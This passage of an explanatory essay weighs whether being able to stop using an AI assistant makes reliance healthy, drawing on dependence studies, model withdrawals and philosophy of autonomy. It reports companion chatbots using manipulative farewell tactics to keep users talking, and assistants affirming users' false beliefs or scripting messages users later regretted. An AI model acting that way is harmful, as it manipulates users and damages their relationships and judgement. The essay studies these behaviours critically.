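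The researchers also compared the scores with questionnaires on internet addiction, attitudes to AI and trust, and found the links they expected with most of them. They did not check whether people with high scores have more trouble stopping. On average, the 387 participants disagreed most with the statement about feeling less confident without the assistant, rating it 1.87 out of 6, even though all of them used an assistant daily or said they relied on one meaningfully.

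*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* provides a very small test of that, because Oh and colleagues used the six practical statements to choose their participants. On a scale of 6 to 36, the ten people they analysed scored from 16 to 30. All ten went four working days without AI, including the one who scored 30. Three people scored 26: an English teacher, a graduate student, and the undergraduate who thought she couldn't do a coding assignment alone. Their identical scores couldn't be used to predict which task each of them would find too hard without AI.

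LLM-D12 does not clearly separate heavy use from an inability to stop. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026) found that more frequent users of assistants scored higher on both halves of the scale. Heavy use may make people dependent, or the scale's statements may partly measure heavy use itself. The Korean group showed the opposite pattern, but with far too few people to settle the question. The four heaviest users, at 21 or more uses a day, averaged 21.5 points, and the two lightest averaged 25.5.

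Another scale, in *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026), uses 20 items to measure how far students keep control of the ideas in their essays and how critically they check what the assistant writes. A teacher may find that more useful than a measure of how much students use the assistant, but a student could let an assistant supply every idea for a term and still be able to write the next essay without it.

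An assessor will learn more by asking about events than about feelings. For example, they can ask when the person last went a whole day without the assistant and what the person did instead, or whether the person has ever tried to use it less and how long that lasted.

### People who say they can't stop

Reddit has many answers to that last question. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, searched its forums for people discussing addiction to chatbots, from ChatGPT's launch to April 2025. They kept 334 entries from 14 forums in which people described having the problem themselves. Of these, 197 described symptoms, and one entry could describe several:

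| Symptom | Entries | Share of the 197 |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots dominate the person's thoughts and behaviour | 109 | 55% |
| Use interferes with work, school or other activities | 63 | 32% |
| Relapse: the person can't cut down despite trying | 45 | 23% |
| Withdrawal: bad feelings when unable to use it | 38 | 19% |

Relapse is the most useful of these signs for the exit test, because the person has in effect already tried to leave and failed. One user kept deleting their ChatGPT account and chats and kept going back. Each case still needs checking, because someone who deletes an app and later reinstalls it may have changed their mind.

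Of 28 entries about simply cutting down or stopping, 13 described it as helpful. Of 19 entries about replacing role-play with invented characters with something similar, such as writing stories, drawing or playing games, 18 were positive. Making real connections helped all four people who had treated a chatbot as a companion, but none of the three who had used it for role-play. These numbers are tiny, but they suggest that a substitute has to provide what the person was getting from the chatbot. A role-player who can't stop when left with an empty evening may stop easily after joining a writing group.

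The study can't show how common any of this is, because Shen and colleagues searched for words such as "addiction" and "hooked", and people who gave up a chatbot without trouble had little reason to write about it. Some critics doubt that chatbot addiction is a real condition, citing a lack of evidence that it seriously impairs people's lives. The entries do describe neglected schoolwork and a declining ability to write, but these are self-reports. An assessor can take repeated failed attempts to quit seriously without deciding whether chatbot addiction is a real condition.

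### When the company ends it

The Reddit users had chosen to stop. At least three times, companies have taken away a companion or model that many people were attached to.

Replika, an app made by Luka, lets people create an AI friend or partner. In early February 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. At about the same time, Luka removed erotic role-play for users everywhere without warning, although many had paid for a romantic version. Users complained that their partners had turned cold overnight and seemed to be different people, and moderators of the main Reddit forum posted links to suicide-prevention services. In late March, Luka let people who had joined before February go back to the old version.

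*Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) studied users' reactions to the update through their posts and then through experiments. The more users felt that their companion's identity had been lost, the more they mourned it and the less they valued its replacement. In a separate survey, users of AI companions reported feeling closer to the companion than to their best human friend. Users could still talk to the companion after the update, so they were grieving over a change in its manner and what it would do.

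Soulmate, a smaller companion app, closed at the end of September 2023 after its maker announced the closure that month, leaving users no old version to go back to. *Deletion, Departure, Death* (Banks, 2024) surveyed 58 of them. Some were indifferent. Others described something close to a bereavement, and said goodbye to their companion or told it about the closure. Several tried to recreate the same character on another platform. Under the exit test, those people had switched platforms, so their grief is poor evidence about whether they could have stopped using a companion altogether.

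GPT-4o's withdrawal affected far more people and happened twice. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. Users protested that they had lost a friend, a writing partner or a working routine, and within about a day the company promised to bring the model back for paying customers. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said users would get plenty of notice if OpenAI ever withdrew it again. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it kept to its decision. It explained that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer models let users adjust their warmth. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1% is still probably hundreds of thousands of people.

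*"Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human"* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 social-media posts from the first protest over GPT-4o. Some people objected because they had built their work around the model and others because they were attached to it. Having the choice taken away turned private complaints into a campaign about users' rights. Some of the distress was therefore anger at how OpenAI had acted, and a person who decided to stop in their own time might feel much less distress.

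### How much notice companies promise

Two weeks' notice was better than none, but Anthropic promises developers who build products on its models at least 60 days' notice before it retires one. In November 2025 Anthropic also committed to keeping the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of all its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. A retired model could therefore return one day, but the commitment gives users no right to talk to it in the meantime.

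The EU's Digital Content Directive of 2019 gives consumers some protection when a service changes. If a change has more than a minor negative effect on the service, the company must tell customers reasonably far in advance, and they can then cancel free of charge within 30 days. This suits someone whose music service has dropped a feature, but it is less help to a person grieving over an AI companion whose personality has changed, because leaving the companion is itself painful.

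Notice matters to the exit test because it makes a forced exit more like a planned one. With two months' notice, the guesthouse owner could find a translator and practise her German. A lonely person could taper off, save old conversations or arrange to see a friend on the day. Neither could do any of that on the morning GPT-4o was withdrawn. An assessor reviewing how badly someone took a withdrawal should therefore first ask how much warning they had.

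### Replies that hold people back

Some companion apps also make it harder to leave a single conversation. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined 1,200 farewells across six of the most popular companion apps. In roughly two out of five, the chatbot's reply used one of six tactics to keep the user there:

- suggesting that the user was leaving too soon
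- hinting at something they would miss, such as a photo
- presenting the companion as hurt or neglected
- pressing the user to answer a question before going
- carrying on as if there had been no goodbye
- describing the companion as physically holding the user back

One of the six, a wellbeing app called Flourish, used none of the tactics, so it is possible to build a companion without them.

De Freitas and his co-authors then ran experiments with about 3,300 American adults, who chatted with a companion and said goodbye. The manipulative replies produced up to 14 times as many further messages as a neutral farewell, though a neutral farewell draws so few that this can still mean only a handful. People stayed out of curiosity or to argue, rather than for enjoyment. Those who noticed the manipulation were more inclined to give up the app, especially when the reply was needy or controlling.

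These experiments measured extra minutes in one conversation, so they don't show that such replies stop anyone from giving up an app for good. But they do make transcripts harder to interpret, because a user who says goodbye four times before leaving may look compulsive when in fact the app answered each goodbye with a new attempt to keep them talking.

The same pressure can appear when someone tries to close an account. Shen and colleagues found that Character.AI warned people who were deleting their accounts that they would lose, among other things, "the love that we shared". One user found this manipulative and pointed out that children would read it as they tried to leave.

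### Is distress a reliable sign?

Distress at giving up an assistant makes leaving harder, and reliance that would be distressing to end counts as dependence, but neither fact shows that the user can't leave. The pain may come entirely from losing something beneficial. People grieve when a friend emigrates or a dog dies, and their grief doesn't mean they were trapped in the relationship. The guesthouse owner may have cried for a week when her neighbour moved to Braga, but she still opened for breakfast every morning.

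How distress develops after a user stops using an assistant is more informative than how strong it is. Ordinary grief usually eases, with some bad days, and the mourner keeps eating, working and answering the phone. A user who can no longer leave is more like the Reddit user who said that anything except the chatbot made their chest hurt, and who reinstalled the app every time they deleted it. The assessor should look at what the person stops doing and whether they start again. If a month later they are sad but have gone back to work and rung their sister, they could leave, even if they said on the first night that they couldn't.

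The opposite mistake is easier to make, because a person can lose the ability to stop without being upset. The Korean undergraduate said of coding without ChatGPT, "I don't think I really have the will to learn it either", because it helped her so well. She didn't sound distressed, and she would probably score low on a scale that measures unease. She would have no reason to feel uneasy unless ChatGPT failed the night before a deadline.

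## Whether being able to stop is necessary

The Korean undergraduate was content to leave her coding to ChatGPT, and as long as ChatGPT kept working, she lost little that she cared about. Some people would still call her reliance unhealthy because they think reliance is legitimate only if the user could stop. The strong form of this claim requires that the user be able to undo the reliance, while the weak form requires only that they be able to stop and manage tolerably.

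In terms of the guesthouse figures, the strong form requires the fallback to be worth at least what it was before the reliance began (a ≥ a0), and the weak form requires it to reach the minimum (a ≥ m). The guesthouse owner meets only the weak form. Someone whose fallback was below the minimum to begin with could fully reverse the reliance and still fall short of the minimum, meeting only the strong form. The strong form is therefore not always more demanding, and a counterexample to one form may not be a counterexample to the other.

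### Reliance that nobody wants to end

A person with type 1 diabetes makes almost no insulin and usually dies within days or weeks of stopping injections. Her reliance passes the strong form, since stopping would return her to her condition before treatment, when she was dying, but it completely fails the weak form. Nobody thinks her reliance is unhealthy, so the weak form can't be right as a general rule.

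Glasses are a less extreme example. They don't weaken the eyes, so a short-sighted man can undo his reliance by taking them off. If he is mildly short-sighted, he can manage without them, but if he is severely short-sighted, he can't drive or safely cross a busy road.

In a long marriage, one spouse may do all the cooking and the other all the tax returns. After forty years, neither could go back to doing both as they did when single. Most widows and widowers learn to manage, though often after a miserable year. This example refutes the strong form of the requirement, unless every couple ought to rotate the chores, but it doesn't refute the weak form.

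Professions divide work more thoroughly. A family doctor may have delivered babies as a trainee but sent every expectant mother to the maternity unit for the twenty years since. She couldn't go back to deliveries without retraining, and she couldn't run her practice if all maternity units vanished. Her patients are safer because she refers them. This arrangement fails both forms of the test, yet almost everyone prefers it.

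The case closest to AI assistants is a researcher who decides never to learn to code. One of the Korean graduate students made a similar choice. Suppose an ecologist who counts wading birds has an assistant write all her analyses. She never had the skill, so she has no loss to reverse, but she couldn't analyse next season's counts without the assistant. If she would rather spend the time in the field, she doesn't seem to have done anything wrong.

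| Case | Could they undo it? | Could they manage without it? | Form it defeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin | Yes, fatally | No | Weak |
| Strong glasses | Yes | Not for driving | Weak |
| Spouses who divide the chores | No | Usually, in time | Strong |
| Family doctor and maternity unit | Not without retraining | No | Both |
| Ecologist who never learns to code | Yes | Not for her analyses | Weak, if she can hire nobody |

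The last row is the least secure. The ecologist could probably pay a programmer or ask a colleague, which would give her a fallback, so she would pass the weak form. A defender can also set the minimum low enough that a delayed paper counts as managing. Neither argument works for insulin.

### Judging by what happens to the user

If the ability to stop isn't what makes reliance acceptable, something else must be. Sharma and colleagues, who rated the Claude conversations for signs of reliance, call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions go against their values. This definition of harm doesn't mention stopping, and they write that it "concerns outcomes, not capacities".

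On this account, losing a skill disempowers a person only when the skill is integral to seeing the world accurately, judging authentically or acting on one's values. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but now has GPS is given as an example of a harmless loss. Relying on insulin, glasses or a maternity unit is also clearly not disempowering by this standard.

The ecologist is a harder case. Suppose the assistant's code silently drops one winter's counts, and a shrinking population of birds appears to be growing. She now has a false belief about what she studies, and someone who could read the code might have caught the error. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) explains why such errors are easy to miss. A broken shovel looks broken, and radiologists learn how MRI scans can go wrong, but AI systems usually give no comparable warning. Users have only a general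 impression of how reliable the system is and can't tell which answers to doubt. The ecologist therefore needs a way to notice mistakes while the assistant is running, such as comparing each result with the raw counts or having a colleague read the code. This is a different ability from writing the analysis herself.

The outcome standard can miss the loss of an ability that someone doesn't need today but will need next year. Sharma and colleagues could see only single conversations, so they framed their definition around how well a person is doing within a given situation. Yet the same paper also treats capacities as important, describing what matters as "the capacity to sense, evaluate, and respond". A fair reading is that a few lost skills matter a great deal, though most don't.

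In the same study, conversations with more severe reliance more often had the potential to distort the user's beliefs, judgements or actions. Both ratings came from the same model reading the same text, so the link may be partly an artefact. Still, even someone who denies that severe reliance is harmful in itself has reason to treat it as a warning sign.

Ordinary users see it differently. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, participants treated declining ability as central to AI dependence. This tells us how people use the word, but a decline in ability doesn't by itself make reliance unhealthy. The family doctor's skill at deliveries has declined too, and the maternity unit is still the right place for her patients.

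### What a person would endorse

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, says that acceptable forms of reliance are those "that a person would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it. It treats the case differently if the person has said they want to improve their own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that dependence isn't in their interest. It also says that when someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support.

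The document dates from January 2026, and the web edition, Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, had the same sentences on reliance that June. Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) describes a September panel where the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, one of the document's outside reviewers, read aloud from the January version's nearby lines on excessive engagement. At the same event Neerav Kingsland, of Anthropic's internal think tank, declined to promise that Claude follows the document 100 percent of the time. The document is a statement of aims, and it guides an assistant during a conversation, when the assistant usually can't find out whether the user could manage alone.

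This standard does not depend on the ability to stop either. After a moment's thought, the insulin user and the man with strong glasses would both endorse their reliance.

"On reflection" has to mean more than being pleased at the time. Sharma and colleagues found that, in user-submitted ratings, conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower got a thumbs-up more often than average. The person also has to know the relevant facts. A woman may calmly approve of an assistant that keeps confirming a false suspicion about her brother, but her approval doesn't count until she learns that the suspicion is false.

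Judging reliance by endorsement can lead to a different conclusion from judging it by outcomes, even when the facts are known. Suppose a man has an assistant write all his letters to his daughter, and each letter is accurate and expresses what he feels. Judged by outcomes, nothing has gone wrong. But he may realise that he can no longer find the words himself, and mind a good deal. The endorsement standard counts this as a problem, which seems right, because he minds losing an ability and he gets to say whether that loss mattered.

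### Giving up one ability to gain others

Buijsman and colleagues go further and argue that dependence can make a person more autonomous. By autonomy they mean making decisions and acting on values that are significantly one's own, which also requires competence. Someone can lose autonomy in one area and keep it everywhere else. They argue that a programmer who loses some of his ability to write code unaided may lose nothing important if he now produces better code with an assistant than he did without one. People often accept dependence in one task and get more control over their larger goals in return.

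Patients have long relied on doctors or relatives to help them think through medical choices. A blog post from 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, applies an idea from the philosopher Joel Anderson to clinical software. According to the post, patients who rely on others in this way can remain autonomous, and may understand their own values better, as long as they still feel that the decision is theirs.

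The guesthouse figures show how dependable the help must be for such a trade to pay. If the assistant is worth v and is available for a fraction q of the time, its owner gets qv + (1 − q)a on average. She is ahead of where she began when that exceeds a0, which means

q > (a0 − a) ÷ (v − a) = (15 − 10) ÷ (30 − 10) = 0.25

An assistant that worked only one month in three would still leave her better off on average than she was three years ago. If the tourist office closes its German desk and her fallback drops to 2, the break-even fraction rises to 13 ÷ 28, or about 0.46, which any commercial assistant easily exceeds. But she could then no longer manage without the assistant, so the first long outage could close the guesthouse, a risk the average doesn't reflect. The argument for trading abilities away works for averages, but it needs a separate rule for the bad months.

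Buijsman and colleagues believe that losing control over one's decisions and values is much more problematic than losing the ability to code or do mental arithmetic. One reason may be that people need judgement to decide which other abilities to give up, and to change their minds later.

### What defenders of the test reply

Insulin patients can't stop taking the drug, but it is regulated and several companies make it, so they can switch. Switching protects them less than it seems to. In the United States, three companies have long sold nearly all the insulin, and its average price nearly tripled between 2002 and 2013. In 2024 one of them, Novo Nordisk, withdrew its long-acting insulin Levemir from the American market. Patients could move to another brand, which protected them somewhat from one company's decision but hardly at all from prices that all three were raising. Where insulin users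 are secure, it is mostly because of regulators, public health systems and insurers.

The reply therefore keeps the verdict on insulin by replacing the original test, which concerned what the patient could do if the injections stopped. The new test concerns who could cut off her supply or worsen its terms, and what prevents them, so a person who would be helpless alone can pass it. It may well be the better test, but it requires the assessor to examine contracts, laws and competitors instead of the user's skills.

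AI assistants do rather badly on this new test. Few rules oblige a company to keep an assistant available, and ChatGPT users had two weeks' notice of GPT-4o's final withdrawal. The guesthouse owner would lose far less without her assistant than the insulin patient would without insulin, but her access is much less protected.

Another reply is that a user's endorsement of her reliance may itself be a product of that reliance. *Safeguarding Autonomy* (2025), a paper on automated decision systems, warns that people who let a system make judgements for them may eventually lose the ability to reflect on those judgements. Dorri and Zwick suggest that users who keep asking an assistant what they decided last time may come to see themselves as less able to cope without it, especially if they lacked confidence to begin with. If so, such a user might endorse the reliance because she has come to underrate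 herself. Neither paper tests its claim.

A little evidence suggests that people judge their own dependence on AI badly. In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study of junior software developers, nearly all agreed that AI creates dependence, but nearly all denied being dependent themselves. One thought that colleagues became "hostage to a prompt" but that he was fine. Some of them may have been right about themselves. *AI-Mediated Self* (Mun et al., 2026), a review of research on AI and the self, separates perceived autonomy, the feeling of being free, from material autonomy, the real authority and practical capacity to decide. Asking people whether they endorse their reliance may measure only perceived autonomy.

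This reply is strongest when the user has handed over the judgement that the endorsement depends on. The ecologist gave up coding, but she can still think well about whether to learn it. Someone who asks an assistant whether each of her friendships is worth keeping, however, may end up asking it whether she relies on it too much.

The reply that reliance discredits a person's endorsement of it would rule out too much. Everyone's preferences come from somewhere, and the insulin patient couldn't endorse anything without insulin. Ignorance of the facts discredits an endorsement, and so does judgement weakened by the reliance. A pause helps with both, so stopping is useful, but it matters less than the necessity claim implies. A person who has gone a few weeks without the assistant has better grounds for an opinion about it, although in the first days they may just miss it. Where a pause would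 be dangerous, friends who knew the person before the reliance began can supply some of the same evidence.

The remaining reply, the argument from power, is that a supplier can change its terms if nobody can leave. That is true, but having a fallback of one's own is only one protection. A wife with no money of her own could learn a trade in case her kind husband changes, or the law could entitle her to a share of the property and a pension if they part. Either would protect her, but only the first requires her to be able to live on her own earnings. So this reply, too, supports demanding a secure supply.

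### When a user should still be able to stop

Stopping is therefore not necessary for healthy reliance in general. What survives is a requirement whose strength varies from case to case, and the guesthouse owner's insurance problem gives a rough way to measure it. Let c be the yearly cost of keeping up a fallback, p the chance in a given year that the user has to do without the assistant, and H the harm if that happens with nothing to turn to. Keeping the fallback makes sense when

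c < p × H

Higher stakes raise H. An unreliable service raises p, and so does a provider's power to change the service so much that the user would want to leave.

With p at 0.1, the owner's 200-a-year share of the German desk was worth paying once the harm exceeded 2,000. Now add another one-in-ten chance, that her provider raises its price or spoils its German past bearing. If she has no rival to go to, p is 0.2 and she should pay once the harm exceeds 1,000. If she can switch easily, she can ignore every event that affects only one company. Suppose that leaves a chance of 0.02 that something takes out all the assistants at once. The desk is then worth 200 a year only if the harm exceeds 10,000. (All these figures are invented, and people reasonably pay more than the expected loss to avoid ruin.)

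In that calculation, being able to switch assistants is almost as good as being able to stop using them, and in practice this will often be true. Italy's 2023 order halted ChatGPT but left GitHub's coding assistant running. For everyday letters, recipes and code, an account with another company protects the user against most of what could go wrong, provided she has kept her own notes and the other assistant does the job about as well.

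It covers much less when a failure would be grave, because then even a small p matters. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026), a theoretical paper, proposes that clinicians regularly practise unaided and commit to a judgement before the software displays its own. In defence and aerospace, where an enemy may jam or cut off the system, it calls for rotations in which operators work without algorithmic support, and for managers to count unaided performance, as well as the state of the equipment, as part of readiness. Navigators, as in the GPS example, have already faced this problem. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching celestial navigation in the late 1990s and brought it back in 2015, partly because of worry about attacks on GPS.

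The same paper criticises rules on human oversight, such as those in the EU's AI Act, for requiring a human to be present without specifying how competent that person must be. This is a little unfair to the Act, which requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence and training. But it doesn't require overseers to remain able to do the work alone. Buijsman and colleagues cite studies in which doctors, auditors and financial staff lost knowledge or confidence after relying on decision software. They think this matters most for people who have to monitor the system's quality and people who must sometimes decide without it. Having a second supplier doesn't help either group much, because monitors have to judge the new system too, and a soldier without a connection can't use either system.

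Being able to switch assistants is also no substitute for being able to stop when the rivals share the fault, as when every assistant on the market flatters its users. It doesn't help someone attached to one model either. One of the junior developers admitted that just having to give up Claude and use only GPT "would wreck me". This developer could switch to another company's product, but so far that option offers very little security.

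Finally, some people are supposed to acquire the ability themselves. The boy with the French exercises is meant to learn French, and neither a choice of five assistants that will do the exercises for him nor a law guaranteeing that one will always be available helps him do that. For him the necessity claim holds, but even its strong form is too weak, because undoing the reliance would not teach him the French he missed.

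## Whether being able to stop is sufficient

The boy with the French exercises could stop using his assistant tomorrow, but he still wouldn't know French. Adults are different because nobody has set them a syllabus. If an adult could stop at any time and manage well without the assistant, one could argue that her reliance is her own business, even if it looks odd to her family.

### The case for leaving people alone

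Part of the case is that staying is evidence of benefit. If the guesthouse owner could go back to her dictionary any day and doesn't, she presumably gets more from the assistant. Economists reason the same way when they infer what something is worth from the fact that people keep buying it. The inference is much stronger when people are free to leave, since someone who can't leave will stay whatever she thinks of the arrangement.

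The rest of the case is that outsiders judge badly. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that ordinary people know their own circumstances far better than anyone else can, and that when the public interferes in someone's private life, it probably does so wrongly. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, bystanders recognised dependent users by habits such as treating a chatbot as the "go-to solution for everything" or telling other people to just ask ChatGPT. A blind man who has an assistant read him every label and street sign could look dependent by the first of these signs.

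The research on Claude conversations gives this view some support. Sharma and colleagues say that deferring to someone is not a problem in itself, and that adults sometimes choose relationships in which they give up authority. In its summary of the study, Anthropic stresses that the users at risk were not passive victims. They asked Claude what to do or to write something for them, and usually accepted the answer with little resistance.

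Mill argued that no one should be allowed to sell himself into slavery, because that would be using freedom to give up freedom. He also doubted that any promise outside money matters should be impossible to take back. So liberals already care about exit, and this section tests whether exit is all they need to care about.

### Harm done before anyone leaves

Suppose a man is arguing with his sister about their mother's care. One night he asks an assistant for a message that will finally make her understand, sends what it writes, and wakes to find that she has blocked him. He can stop using assistants that morning, which would keep him from sending another message like it, but he can't undo the one he sent.

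Sharma and colleagues found signs of this in real conversations. In one group of about 50, people had sent messages that Claude drafted or coached them to write to romantic interests, relatives or former partners. Many regretted it at once, feeling that the message had not sounded like them or that they should have trusted their own intuition. Some had been rejected or had made a quarrel worse. More broadly, when people handed over personal decisions, Claude most often supplied a complete script. Some scripts for romantic messages specified the emojis and how many hours to wait before replying.

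The researchers use the term "actualised action distortion" for conversations that contain signs, such as regret, that someone acted against their own values. They found such signs in 0.018% of the 1.5 million conversations they examined (95% confidence interval 0.016% to 0.021%), or roughly 270.

The true rate is probably higher. Someone who regrets a message may never tell the assistant, or may do so in a new conversation, which the researchers could not connect to the old one. Others don't realise that they acted against their values, or realise it years later. Some of the counted cases may also be false. Claude Opus 4.5 looked for these signs only in conversations it had already rated as risky, and about 13,000 carried a moderate or severe risk of this kind. If it wrongly identified regret in 1 in 100 of those, about half of the 270 would be mistakes. The missing cases seem likely to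 outnumber the false ones, though nobody has counted either.

Defenders of the exit test can say that the fault lies in the advice and not in the reliance. A friend can also talk someone into sending a stupid message, and so can an assistant on the first day of use. This is largely right, and better advice would help. But the harm isn't independent of reliance. Among the risky conversations, signs that people had actually come to harm were more common when reliance was more severe, and the link was stronger still for emotional attachment and for treating the assistant as an authority. (Again, the same model made all the ratings.)

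The comparison with human advisers also suggests that being able to stop is not sufficient. Sharma and colleagues note that a doctor could similarly disempower a patient, because the doctor controls access to medicines and shapes how the patient understands her own health. Medicine addresses this through ethical training and principles that require doctors to respect patients' choices and act in their interests. People still consider these safeguards necessary even though patients can change doctors.

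The man's sister, who may never have used an assistant, was hurt by his reliance on one. His freedom to stop does not help her, so it is hard to call his reliance a purely private matter.

### Why staying is weak evidence

People can be pleased with an assistant that is doing them harm. Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025, and found that potentially disempowering ones received above-average approval. This held for all three risks they studied: distorted beliefs, value judgements and actions.

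People who showed signs of having acted against their values rated their conversations well below average. This is weak evidence that users learn from experience, because the researchers used regret as one of the signs to pick out these conversations, and people who express regret naturally give poor ratings. The result for false beliefs is more informative. People who had adopted a distorted belief, and in some cases acted on it, still rated their conversations above average. Some had ended relationships, moved house or confronted people they thought were conspiring against them. Most went on believing, so although they were free to leave, they saw no reason to.

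People give a thumbs-up in a second, often straight after hearing what they hoped to hear, so it is not a considered judgement. Those who rate conversations may not be typical, and the researchers could not know how the same person would have rated a different answer. Someone who has used an assistant for three years has had far more time to form an opinion, but people often keep using an assistant without ever deciding to. Hardly anyone reconsiders each month whether to keep using one, so a long stay may reflect three years of pleasant moments without any considered judgement.

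Even a careful decision to keep using an assistant doesn't show that it has left the user better off. Suppose the guesthouse owner's assistant has deteriorated and is now worth only 12 a month to her, while the value of managing with her dictionary has fallen from 15 to 9. (These figures are invented, like the earlier ones.) She could stop using the assistant, since she needs only 8, but she stays because she correctly judges that it is better than her dictionary this month. She is still 3 a month worse off than before she started using it.

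Suppose that she stops and that practice raises her fallback steadily from 9 to 15 over a year. For the first six months she does worse than she would have with the assistant, losing 9 in total. She makes this up over the next six months, and after that she is 3 a month better off, so she should stop if she plans to run the guesthouse for more than a year. But a two-week trial without the assistant would persuade her to go back, because her fallback would have risen only to about 9.25. Staying shows only that the assistant is better than what she would have tomorrow, not that it is better than what she gave up or could get back.

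### Users who no longer want to leave

Some people could leave but have lost the wish to. Philosophers call something similar "adaptive preferences", a term the social theorist Jon Elster introduced. His model was Aesop's fox, who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* describes preferences "unconsciously accommodated to oppressive social conditions". Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, considered women in India who had put up with violence or unequal pay partly because they had come to see it as a woman's lot. She concluded that some of people's actual preferences are a bad basis for policy.

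With AI assistants, the worry is that a user loses an ability, then loses interest in it, and then sincerely reports that she doesn't miss it. *The Intercepted Self* (2025) points out that behaviour also forms preferences, although people usually assume that preferences determine behaviour. It leaves open whether an assistant should preserve a user's existing preferences or encourage legitimate changes in them, and what, if anything, would make a change legitimate.

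The comparison with the fox is awkward, though, because he couldn't reach the grapes, whereas these users can stop using the assistant. If the guesthouse owner still wrote German well but had lost interest in writing letters, that would be an ordinary change of taste. The comparison fits better if she has stopped wanting to write in German because it has become slow and embarrassing. She could still manage without the assistant, but writing without it has become worse, and her wishes have adjusted to that.

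Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, makes the stronger claim that no reward can compensate for lost autonomy. He recalls that slave owners in the American South defended slavery by claiming that their slaves were happy, and quotes Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, replying that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. The example is a strong reply to people who defend captivity, but it is weak evidence about users who are free to stop. Douglass was also saying that observers had mistaken misery for contentment, which is a reason to distrust outsiders' judgments, as Mill recommended.

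*The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, a theoretical paper from June 2026, describes an AI-specific version of this worry, which it calls "preference inversion". Preference inversion occurs only when a person prefers to keep delegating, can no longer do the task unaided to the required standard, and discounts or denies the loss. Someone who prefers an assistant because it does the job better is delegating rationally if she either keeps the ability or accurately recognises what she has given up.

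The guesthouse owner could meet all three conditions and still pass the exit test. She prefers the assistant. Her fallback has dropped from 15 to 10, so she can manage without the assistant but can't write as well as she used to. If she still thinks her German is as good as it was, she denies the loss. The Korean undergraduate who couldn't face coding without ChatGPT meets the first two conditions but not the third, because she was quite open about what she couldn't do.

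The paper offers no data on whether or how often preference inversion happens. It does propose a test of its wider theory that unaided ability holds up for a while, then drops sharply once someone has delegated enough. Researchers would follow people with and without AI for a long period and periodically have them work unaided. A steady decline would refute the theory. But even a sharp drop would not show that people had, for bad reasons, stopped wanting their abilities back.

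The word "discounts" is a weak point in the definition. A person who denies a loss is making a factual mistake, which she could correct by trying a week without the assistant. But discounting a loss means giving it less weight than someone else thinks it deserves, and the other person may be wrong. The Korean graduate student who decided she was a researcher and not a developer could fairly say she had weighed the loss and found it small.

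### Does this justify overriding people?

A theory that lets outsiders dismiss what contented people say they want can be used to justify controlling their lives. Feminist philosophers have argued about this for years, mostly over women who stay with violent partners. *Adaptive Preferences*, a survey of what ordinary people think about such a case, divides the theories into those on which the woman has a defect, such as irrationality or a lack of autonomy, and those on which she may be responding soundly to the options she has.

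In *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* (2020), Serene Khader criticises the view that people are autonomous only under idealised social conditions. She argues that if this were true, appeals to autonomy could no longer limit paternalism in the real world, where conditions are never ideal. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of her earlier book, *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, she proposes treating oppressed people as agents making reasonable choices among poor options. On her account, their preferences are a problem because they don't lead to flourishing lives.

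The same caution applies to the relatives of heavy users, and to companies and regulators. Sharma and colleagues say that an AI risks disempowering users when it substitutes its own value judgements for theirs, however good its intentions. A mother who deletes her adult son's companion app for his own good also risks disempowering him.

Nussbaum partly avoids the problem by arguing that policy should aim at what people are able to do and let them decide whether to do it. Someone who fasts and someone who starves both go without food, for example, but the person fasting could eat. For AI assistants, this would mean making sure that a user can leave and knows she can, and then respecting her decision to stay. On this view, suspecting that someone's preferences have adapted is a good reason to ask her about them and suggest she try going without the assistant, but not to take it away.

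Emotional dependence may make stopping harder. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns that it could impair people's ability to make free and informed decisions and expose them to manipulation. Someone might then cope well without an AI companion but be unable to bring herself to give it up. The usual exit test would miss this because it covers only whether she would manage without the companion. Repeated failed attempts to quit are the best available sign of this problem, and a better reason for others to step in than contentment is.

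### Costs that only a comparison reveals

A user can also be free to stop and thinking clearly, but unaware of a harm. In the deactivation experiment by Zhao and colleagues, 84.4% of participants said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. Yet those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely than the comparison group. Someone who uses an assistant for spreadsheets has no reason to consider loneliness when deciding whether to keep it.

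Stopping might not reveal this downside to her either. The average effect was so small that one person could hardly distinguish it from an ordinary good fortnight, and the researchers detected it only by comparing hundreds of people. A defender of the exit test can reasonably answer that a downside this small hardly matters, and that people who read about it can decide for themselves. Television, long commutes and working from home have similar hidden downsides, and few people would call all of them unhealthy. Still, her choice to stay is evidence only about the downsides she knows of.

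### What has to be added to exit

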